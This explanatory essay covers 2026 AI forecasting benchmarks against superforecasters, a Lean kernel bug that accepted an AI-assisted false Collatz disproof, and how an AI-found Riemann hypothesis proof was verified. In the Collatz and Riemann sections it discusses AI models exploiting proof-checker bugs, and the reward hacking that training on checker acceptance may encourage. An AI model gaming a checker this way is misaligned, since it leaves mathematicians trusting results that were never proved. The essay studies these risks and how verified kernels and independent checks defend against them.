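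*AIA Forecaster* (2025) made an earlier claim of parity, reporting that its AI system's results on ForecastBench questions were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'. The system answered those questions after they had resolved. In its review *AI forecasting in 2026*, the forecasting platform Metaculus says it distrusts such tests because a system that searches the web can find pages written after the event. The system's developers estimated that this affected 1.65% of search results. They also ran a live test, but it had only 64 questions and compared the system with market prices.

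The July 2026 results came from forecasts made before the events. AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In the July results, a system from Cassi AI became the first to overtake them on market questions. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall.

### What the scores can show

For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would give the superforecasters a lead at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. The data therefore show neither that the superforecasters are better nor that the two sides are equal. A much worse system could get a high p-value if it had answered few enough questions. The Forecasting Research Institute warned that many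 of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, that the results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

On market questions, Dominus calculated an adjusted score of −0.0220 for Cassi's system (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055). The superforecasters' score was −0.0173 (95% interval −0.0354 to −0.0016). Cassi's lead of 0.0047 is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is about 0.012. If the true difference is that small, an 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 50 times as much data, or about 3,000 resolved questions for each side. Fewer would be enough if both sides answered the same questions, because an unexpected event would then hurt both scores.

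Luck may explain some of Cassi's recent rise. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported market scores of 80.3 for superforecasters and 75.8 for the best AI system. By Dominus's figures, 75.8 was slightly worse than the market price at the time. Cassi's August score was better than the price by 0.022, an improvement of about 0.024 in four months, compared with the Institute's estimated trend of 0.015 a year for market questions.

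The superforecasters' published index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 over the same period, although their forecasts hadn't changed. ForecastBench calculates the index by adding the average difficulty of all its market questions back to the adjusted score, and that average had risen by 37%. Published scores from different months are therefore not comparable.

Another objection is that AI developers get many attempts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey respondent who expected that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". For example, if 20 slightly inferior systems each have an independent 10% chance of outscoring the superforecasters by luck, there is an 88% chance that at least one will.

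Dominus tested whether any of 527 entries had beaten the market price that forecasters saw. After correcting for the number of tests, none had. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters had, but chance would produce about two such results. Dominus defends looking at these two anyway because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That defence is good for the superforecasters, a single group chosen in 2024, but weaker for Cassi's system, which the Institute singled out because it already had a high score on the same benchmark.

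Early scores can also mislead. ForecastBench has a preliminary leaderboard for new systems, which covers only dataset questions and typically starts ranking a system after about ten days. In March 2026 four DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on it, but by mid-April three had slipped below as more questions resolved. By July, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters. One lucky entry can't explain that many, but all 17 are compared with the same human score, so if the superforecasters were unlucky with their questions in 2024, every AI system looks better by comparison.

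### A human score from 2024

Good Judgment's main complaint is that the AI systems keep improving while the human score stays fixed. The superforecasters also worked largely alone, with little chance to revise their forecasts. About eight of them answered each question, whereas Good Judgment says it normally uses at least 16, who discuss their reasoning and update as news arrives. It cites randomized trials in which teams beat individuals. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but these are good reasons to think that superforecasters can do better than their ForecastBench score, though nobody has measured how much better on these questions.

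The xAI entry that Bastani and colleagues described averaged eight forecasts, and Cassi's combined several models. These entries weaken an objection from a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post, who thought the comparison was unfair to AI because it matched a single model against the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members.

The Institute agrees that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. It had not published any results from that round by early December. Good Judgment expects that repeating the same design will only "reset the clock".

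Since 2024, Metaculus has run a more direct comparison in which ten of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions, so no adjustment for difficulty is needed. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. In the spring 2026 round, it chose the bot team based on results from other questions, so luck on the shared questions couldn't affect the selection.

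| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

Zero would mean that the bots and the professionals performed equally well. The scores are logarithmic, so −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −1.25 means about 1% less. The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval here is estimated from the p-value of 0.935.

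Metaculus warns against calling the spring result a tie, because 99 questions are too few to show that the true difference is zero. But they are enough to rule out a deficit as large as the one in 2025, which is the best evidence that the gap has nearly closed. Nine of the ten individual professionals still beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. Despite working with an AI forecasting company, de Neufville (2026) is more cautious in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, comparing the bots' successes in open tournaments to exhibition results. The Metaculus scores support the claim that teams of bots equal top humans on questions that resolve within a few months, but not yet the claim that they beat them.

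### Copying the market price

On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the platform's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied this price. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Copying works because crowds forecast well. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened.

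Good Judgment complained in July that nobody had checked whether the leading systems were also copying prices. Dominus then calculated that a system that only copied the displayed price would score 70.9 on the Brier Index, and one that only copied the more recent price on the day forecasts are due would score 72.3. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, so copying alone can't explain the Cassi system's result.

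Copying the price could explain much of the weaker systems' performance. The Institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the price, which is barely better than always answering 50%. They scored 68.1 with it, but would have done better by submitting the price unchanged. Of the 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown.

The superforecasters saw market prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. Cassi's system compares its own forecast with the price and reconsiders if they differ a lot, which improved an earlier version's score by nearly 0.01. Both sides used the same kind of information, so using prices doesn't make the comparison unfair. But either side's market scores are weak evidence of how well it would forecast a question that no market covers.

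Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test of an AI system on US interest-rate decisions. The system did as well as the market, but according to its written reasoning for one meeting, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment contrasts this with its superforecasters, who gave a September 2025 rate cut a 100% chance when the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but that outcome is only about 9% more likely under a 100% forecast than under a 92% forecast, so it is weak evidence that the superforecasters predict better than the market.

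### Who decides that something happened

Many dataset questions name the source that will decide them. One was whether, "according to Wikipedia", the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record on a certain date, so an uncorrected mistake on Wikipedia would be scored as the right answer. The question about riots in the Philippines depends on which incidents ACLED's staff classify as riots. Datasets also change, and ForecastBench rescores its questions against the latest version, which lets it correct errors. But a forecast that counted as right in one month may therefore count as wrong in the next.

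For market questions, ForecastBench accepts the platform's decision. On Polymarket, traders can challenge a proposed outcome, and holders of a digital token called UMA vote on cases that remain disputed.

One such case was about whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. In June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news organisations called a suit. The rules required a consensus of credible reporting. The token holders voted No, which angered traders who thought the photographs had settled the question. Everyone agreed on what Zelensky had worn but not on whether it counted as a suit.

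A second Polymarket dispute concerned whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April 2025. The token holders voted Yes in late March, although the two countries had not reached a final agreement. One large holder reportedly controlled about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the outcome went against its users' expectations but refused refunds. The two governments signed a deal on 30 April.

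A forecaster who gave that deal a 5% chance by the deadline would have received a Brier score of 0.90 on the question instead of 0.0025. If one of the superforecasters' 57 market questions had resolved wrongly in this way, their average would be about 0.016 worse, more than three times the gap between them and Cassi's system. The difficulty adjustment would offset most of that difference if traders had also thought the event unlikely, because the market price would score almost as badly.

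Alexander complains about people gaming the resolution criteria on prediction markets. Metaculus excluded annulled questions and others with resolution problems from its comparison. Disputed resolutions add noise to both sides' scores, but would favour one side only if the errors tended to match its forecasts.

### Distant answers and missing ones

Two years after the superforecasters made their forecasts, only 57 of their 90 market questions had resolved. Dominus also counts 521 resolved dataset forecasts, but these come from about 110 questions with several deadlines each. The longest deadline that had passed was one year. The three-year results are due in July 2027 and the ten-year results in 2034.

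By the time ten-year forecasts from 2024 can be scored in 2034, nobody will be choosing between the AI systems of 2026 and a panel from 2024. Judging now which is better at ten-year forecasts requires assuming that skill over weeks and months carries over to years. That may be right, but quick access to current data often helps with short-range questions and matters much less over a decade.

As a partial substitute for actual outcomes, the original design of ForecastBench scored unresolved market questions against the platform's latest crowd forecast. This gives an early result but treats the crowd's opinion as the correct answer. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 30% chance, one forecaster copies that, and another says 70%. The first forecaster scores a perfect 0 for now and the second scores 0.16. If the event then happens, the first forecaster's score becomes 0.49 and the second's becomes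 0.09.

Even a short delay in resolving a question can matter when there are few questions. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared forecasts for 16 races the day after the election, when Alaska was still too close to call. The superforecasters' Brier score would be 0.086 if the Democrat won there and 0.108 if the Republican did. They would beat Polymarket either way, but the 0.022 difference is larger than the 0.015 lead they would have if the Democrat won.

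Good results on one subject may not carry over to another. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI solved one. Comparing the two groups of forecasters can't reveal an error they share, which shows up only when their forecasts are checked against what happened.

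Some forecasts can never be checked against an outcome. If someone predicts how a party's election win would affect the economy, and the party loses, the prediction can't be scored. If the party wins, nobody sees how the economy would have done otherwise. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are trying to get around this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. This lets them see the missing outcomes, but only for events inside the game.

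## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, July 2026: when a proof checker errs

A computer can check a mathematical proof without a vote like those that settle disputes on Polymarket, but the checking program may contain mistakes. In July 2026, a bug in Lean, the proof checker most popular with mathematicians, caused it to accept an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers.

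### How a proof checker works

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, nearly always by computer, against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A formal proof has to include all the steps that mathematicians usually leave for a specialist to fill in, so it can be enormous. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines. AI now writes such proofs far faster. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran to 13 million lines and took 11 days. Nobody will read 13 million lines, so confidence in the result depends heavily on the program that checks them.

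A complete Lean proof can also be very short:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line is the formal statement that, for any propositions p and q, if h is a proof of "p and q", then "q and p" follows. The second line is the proof. It takes the right-hand part of h, which proves q, and the left-hand part, which proves p, and joins them in that order.

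Lean's logic is a kind of type theory, in which each statement is a type and each proof of it is an object of that type. The kernel works out the type of every part. Here h.right has type q and h.left has type p, so the second line has type "q and p", which matches the statement, and the kernel accepts it. If the two parts were in their original order, the second line would have type "p and q", and the kernel would reject it. The kernel runs the same check whether p is trivial or a famous conjecture, and it has no information about which results mathematicians find plausible.

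For longer proofs, users usually write short commands, which Lean's front end turns into the full chain of steps. They can also write metaprograms, which build proofs and definitions automatically. The front end and metaprograms can contain errors without making Lean unreliable, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. This was the basis for the claim on Lean's front page in June 2026 that its small kernel "guarantees absolute correctness".

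But the kernel itself can be wrong, so Lean's developers recommend exporting important proofs and checking them again with separate programs. The main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

### The conjecture and its "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture concerns a simple procedure. Take a positive whole number. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, triple it and add 1. Then repeat. Starting from 7, this gives

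7, 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. It would be false if some number kept growing forever or got stuck in a loop that doesn't include 1. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) reports that extensive testing has found no such number. But AI had recently found counterexamples to other conjectures, so a disproof of this one seemed possible.

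On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture he had produced with help from AI. Both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that has no valid proof, and reported the bug. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the developers had a fix ready one hour later.

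Kumar used the false disproof to make a point about Lean. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a bet between Max, who works in formal methods and cybersecurity, and Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms. Max says Kumar used the bug "cheekily" in the launch of his company, which relies on a different proof checker that he co-wrote. The disproof is therefore good evidence that a false proof could pass both checkers, but it is not evidence of how often that happens to people trying to write a valid proof.

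### The two bugs

Lean users can define a new type by listing the ways to build its members. A family tree, for example, might consist of a person and a list of smaller family trees. Before checking a nested definition like this, the kernel rewrites it in a simpler form. The rewriting dropped certain unused parts of the definition before the kernel had checked them. A user could put a meaningless expression in one of those parts and use it to derive a contradiction. Lean's front end would have caught the expression, but a metaprogram can bypass the front end and send a definition straight to the kernel.

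Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug in how it handled expressions that extract one component of an object, as h.right does in the short proof above. In the part that Lean skipped, Kumar's disproof used an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted because of this bug. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the fix was about a week old when Gopinathan reported the Lean bug, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

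A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developers had ported that part of the code from the kernel. It was therefore not an independent check on this point.

The Collatz bug was more serious than one the developers had fixed six days earlier. According to the release note (Lean, 2026), Patrick Hulin found the earlier bug with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required running a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel, and it did not affect comparator, the recommended tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs. According to the note for the Collatz fix (Lean, 2026), the Collatz bug worked even against comparator.

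### What overruled the kernel

A proof of False is much worse for a checker than one wrong theorem, because everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a checker has accepted both A and not-A. A implies "A or B" for any statement B, and since not-A rules out A, B follows. A checker that accepts a proof of False can therefore be made to accept both the Collatz conjecture and its negation, so its acceptance of Kumar's disproof was no evidence about the conjecture.

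But rules can lead to a contradiction even when everyone applies them correctly. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. This set is a member of itself exactly when it isn't. The rules for forming sets were at fault, and mathematicians had to replace them. One of the replacements was type theory, the ancestor of Lean's logic.

In July 2026 there was good evidence that Lean's rules were fine and its kernel had failed to apply them. People could point to the expression that broke the rules. Thomas notes that writing the bad definition as ordinary Lean code produces an error from the front end. *Lean4Lean*, a paper about the checker of that name, cites an earlier proof that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory plus some axioms about very large infinite sets is consistent. If the contradiction had followed from Lean's rules, set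 theory with those axioms would have been inconsistent too, which would have been far bigger news than a disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

Lean's rules determine whether a piece of code is a valid proof, just as the rules of Go determine who wins a game. Lean's kernel checks proofs against those rules, but it can make mistakes. Kumar, Gopinathan and others applied those rules correctly and showed that the kernel had been wrong to accept the disproof. Their finding concerned only whether the proof was valid, so they didn't need an opinion about the Collatz conjecture, and the disproof's failure is no evidence that the conjecture is true.

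Max adds that anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could tell that it was cheating. But a famous conjecture attracts reviewers. A false proof of a dull intermediate result, buried in millions of lines of AI-written code, might have gone undetected for much longer.

### Large kernels and second checkers

On 30 July, Paulson, a developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, argued that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for defining new types, including nested ones. Isabelle constructs such types from a few basic axioms, using code outside its kernel, so a mistake in that code can't produce a contradiction. Paulson suspects that other developers avoid these constructions because they are tedious to program.

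Paulson also doubts the value of second checkers. Lean stores a complete record of each proof so that other programs can recheck it, and these records take up a lot of memory. Isabelle doesn't need to keep them because only its kernel's code can create a theorem. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares the practice to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't work either. He acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

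In his account of the bug, published two days later, De Moura doesn't mention Paulson but responds to his point about second checkers. He argues that rechecking still works, because the false disproof needed a different bug in each of two programs, though users have to keep both programs up to date. A fix for the second checker's bug was already available.

A second checker helps much more against accidents than against attacks. Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one faulty proof in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent. Then only about one accidental error in a million will get past both. But an attacker who knows a bug in each checker can try to exploit both bugs in a single proof, as Kumar did, and if that works, both checkers will accept the proof every time.

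After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search for more bugs with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. It found several other mistakes in the kernel, which took six code changes to fix. Nanoda caught all of them. That is some evidence against Paulson's view of second checkers, although people had gone looking for these bugs, and nobody had tried to hide them from nanoda.

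Paulson's argument about large kernels is stronger, but counting reported bugs is a poor way to test it. *Lean4Lean* reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its entire release history. But people were not searching it with the AI models of 2026. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean and had reviewed the Collatz fix, describes a short spike that year in newly discovered bugs in Lean's checkers and other proof assistants (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

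Some users proposed a simpler remedy, restricting metaprograms so that nobody could send such a definition to the kernel. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could also write Lean's stored files directly or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject a bad definition wherever it comes from.

In practice, Lean's developers have moved some way towards Paulson's position. In August Breitner released a tool that uses five basic types to build any type a Lean user can define, with proofs that the result behaves as it should, which is much like what Paulson recommended. The developers are also simplifying the kernel's rules so that checkers are easier to write.

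### Verified kernels

Breitner thought the real fix was a verified checker, one proven never to accept a proof of a false statement. His first attempt, which he began with Claude on 30 July, was a less ambitious checker that justified each of its steps in set theory as it ran. For example, if it concluded that two expressions were equal, it also had to prove that they stood for the same set. It could handle a sizeable part of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use.

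Breitner's next checker, con-leche, needs only one proof, which covers every run. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under his close supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced on 15 October that Lean now included four more kernels, including con-leche, and that users could recheck their work with all of them using a single command.

The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, each statement corresponds to a set, and each accepted proof corresponds to a member of that set. False corresponds to the empty set, so if con-leche accepted a proof of False, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible. This rules out programming mistakes like the one Kumar exploited.

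A checker could avoid accepting false proofs by rejecting everything, but con-leche also accepts valid ones. It checks all of mathlib, which has nearly 300,000 theorems, in about 100 seconds.

The consistency proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system can prove its own consistency if it is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms. Mathematicians have used set theory for more than a century without finding a contradiction in its standard axioms, which is good evidence but not a proof.

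There is also some circularity, because the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof. If that kernel still has a bug, it could in principle have accepted an invalid proof. An ordinary mistake is unlikely to trigger such a bug, since Kumar's disproof had to use a peculiar definition to exploit one particular gap. The worry would be that an AI system exploited a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner has not yet seen one try this with Lean unless told to.

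Even a correct checker depends on other software that may contain bugs. A compiler translates con-leche into instructions for the computer, and a runtime library handles memory and large numbers. In April 2026 *Who watches the watchers* described a memory bug that AI had found in Lean's runtime. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits found another such bug, in a basic function for cutting up text, and used it to make Lean display blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof. According to Lean's manual, those marks mean that the kernel has accepted a proof of the theorem. The kernel's logic was not at fault, and the developers have fixed the function.

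To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used another tool to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The Rust version, con-ron, depends on a different compiler and runtime. De Moura thinks the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both, so a proof that passes both checkers is well protected against this kind of error. He made the same argument for independence about nanoda, but here an attacker would have to find flaws in the compilers or runtimes, because the checking algorithm itself has a proof.

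Rechecking also gets harder as proofs grow. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes how a mathematician tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and quickly ran out of memory. The proof compiled after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, but few people have access to a computer like that. De Moura acknowledges that the current method of rechecking with external kernels does not scale to proofs of this size.

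Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result will survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. Max expects it to happen because developers train AI models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, which tends to encourage attempts to cheat. Thomas also expects more bugs and cheating, but he is betting that experts will catch a false proof quickly because they can export it as inert data and examine it with many different tools. The flaw could also lie in a formal statement that doesn't mean what it appears to mean, which no kernel can detect. In one test, all six kernels accepted a deliberately misworded version of Goldbach's conjecture from *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026).

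## The Riemann hypothesis, November 2026: what a checked proof settles

Less than four months after Lean's kernel accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, mathematicians relied on Lean to judge a much bigger claim. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which nobody had read through. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year and almost all of them are wrong, so experts had good reason to expect another failure. The next day, the Lean community certified the proof as correct.

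### What the hypothesis says

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number *s* greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/4<sup>*s*</sup> + …

For example, ζ(2) = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is about 1.645. For any *s* > 1, ζ(*s*) also equals the product of 1 / (1 − *p*<sup>−*s*</sup>) over all primes *p*, so the function contains information about the primes.

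Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and correspond to points on a plane. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, called the trivial zeros, and at infinitely many other points. According to the hypothesis, those other points all have a real part of 1/2, so they lie on a single vertical line.

The positions of the zeros determine how regularly the primes are spread out. A standard formula predicts about 50,849,235 primes below a billion, about 1,700 more than the actual 50,847,534. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a billion can't be more than about 26,000. For the primes up to any *x* above about 2,700, the limit is √*x* ln *x* / (8π).

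Alpöge's proof also covers the same hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These are relatives of the zeta function that help count primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, where each number is 4 more than the last.

### Four questions about a Lean proof

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions on the blog Xena for anyone who hears that a theorem "was checked in Lean". Does the formal statement mean the same as the ordinary one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement, or only something that looks like it? Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel? The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how Alpöge's proof met each of these criteria, which were the ones used to certify it.

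The first criterion was the easiest to meet, because Lean's main library, Mathlib, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis. In plain words, if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither −2(n + 1) for any whole number n from 0 upwards nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Excluding the numbers −2(n + 1) removes the trivial zeros. The number 1 is excluded because the zeta function has no value there, where its sum grows without limit. Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib uses an arbitrary one at 1, and the exclusion stops that value from affecting the statement.

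A reader also has to trust that the function Mathlib calls `riemannZeta` is the zeta function. Mathlib includes proofs that it equals the infinite sum wherever the sum converges, and that it is differentiable as a complex function everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so `riemannZeta` must be the zeta function. Alpöge also could not have adjusted the statement to suit his proof, because other people had written and checked it beforehand.

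For the second criterion, dozens of people compiled the code, and all got the same exported proof. One of them, Andrew Sutherland of MIT, reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules (files of Lean code) compiled without error on the day of the release.

The third criterion guards against a theorem that looks right on the screen but means something else. This can happen because Lean users can change its notation, and even its definition of the whole numbers. People check for it with a program called comparator, described in The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file that contains the statement with a blank where the proof should go. Comparator then checks that the submitted theorem matches the challenge exactly, including every definition the statement depends on. The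 Lean community wrote a challenge file that used only Mathlib, and the statements matched in checks by two separate programs.

Comparator also checks that a proof uses only permitted axioms, and a Lean command lists the axioms a proof depends on. These checks matter because a user can add any claim to Lean as an axiom, and because an unfinished proof adds an extra axiom to the list. Sutherland found that the proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets a user pick a member from any collection that isn't empty. The third makes objects in the same group equal when a user groups related objects together.

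For the fourth criterion, people ran the proof through several checkers. These were Sutherland's results by the evening of 20 November:

| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | All 175,187 modules | Accepted all |
| nanoda | The whole exported proof | Accepted, in 28 minutes |
| con-leche, latest version | The whole exported proof | Accepted, in about 3 minutes |
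| lean4lean | All 175,187 modules | Accepted all, but five only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
| con-leche and con-ron, older versions | The whole exported proof | No verdict, because they could not handle one of its definitions |

By the certification the next day, con-ron had also accepted the proof, so both verified checkers agreed. The checks cited in the certification ran on an inert export, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with them.

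Claude helped find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland used Claude to run his checks, which might seem to compromise the test's independence. But the other checkers gave the same result, and con-leche was finished before Alpöge released anything. Sutherland also published the logs and the exported proof, and anyone with a fast machine and about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the con-leche check in a few minutes without Claude.

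Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, points out that the proof could be wrong only if all of these programs had failed. The Collatz disproof had to pass only two checkers, neither of them verified.

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original 17 million. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all six of the kernels he ran accepted it in a five-hour run. Because the new version is based on the old one, it isn't a second discovery of the result. But it makes the check much easier to repeat and shows that nearly all of the original lines were unnecessary.

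### Why someone has to read the statement

A proof checker can't tell whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Buzzard illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> if *n* is 3 or more. He writes it in Lean like this:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
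```

The statement is false, because ℕ in Lean includes zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still looks right, and Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement.

This mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone had written the Riemann hypothesis for real numbers *s* instead of complex ones, the statement would be true, because the zeta function's only real zeros are the trivial ones. Mathematicians have long known how to prove this version, so every kernel would accept a proof that established nothing new.

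The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to read because it fits on two lines and Mathlib's maintainers had already vetted the definitions. Other statements are harder. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't have. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement it proves depends on about 5,600 lines of new definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all those definitions carefully.

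He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable evidence against mistakes that would make the statement false. If the definition of one group were wrong, for example, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But somebody still has to look for mistakes that make the statement too easy to prove.

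The results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 show how often formal and ordinary statements can differ. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* counts 377 claimed proofs in 722 papers, across most areas of mathematics. Buzzard found that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but that in about 38 of those cases (13%) the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves a corollary from the same paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive result in its own right. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader told that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

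Johan Commelin, who directs the organisation that maintains Mathlib, told Quanta Magazine that human experts have to compare the two statements by reading the code. An AI model could help, but if the same model had written the formal statement, it would be checking its own work.

OpenAI soon withdrew three of the 722 papers, all in algebraic geometry, because of a misplaced minus sign. None of the three had Lean code, which is weak evidence that Lean catches such errors. About 55% of the papers had no code, so if Lean made no difference, three randomly chosen errors would all be in papers without code about 17% of the time. The three papers also shared the same sign error, so they are closer to one case than three.

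Papers that experts could neither accept nor refute are a better argument for formal proof. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, couldn't identify a specific mistake in several of OpenAI's papers because they were too vague to count as proofs. A Lean proof can't be vague in this way, because the kernel accepts it only if every step is present.

A Lean proof may also fail to match the written proof it accompanies. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, so a successful check of the Lean proof is little evidence that the written one is correct. The Riemann proof avoids this problem because Alpöge released no written proof.

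### Twelve referees and the Kepler conjecture

Before proof checkers were practical, mathematicians tested each other's proofs by reading them. That worked badly for the Kepler conjecture, proposed in 1611. The conjecture is that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, where the balls fill about 74% of the space.

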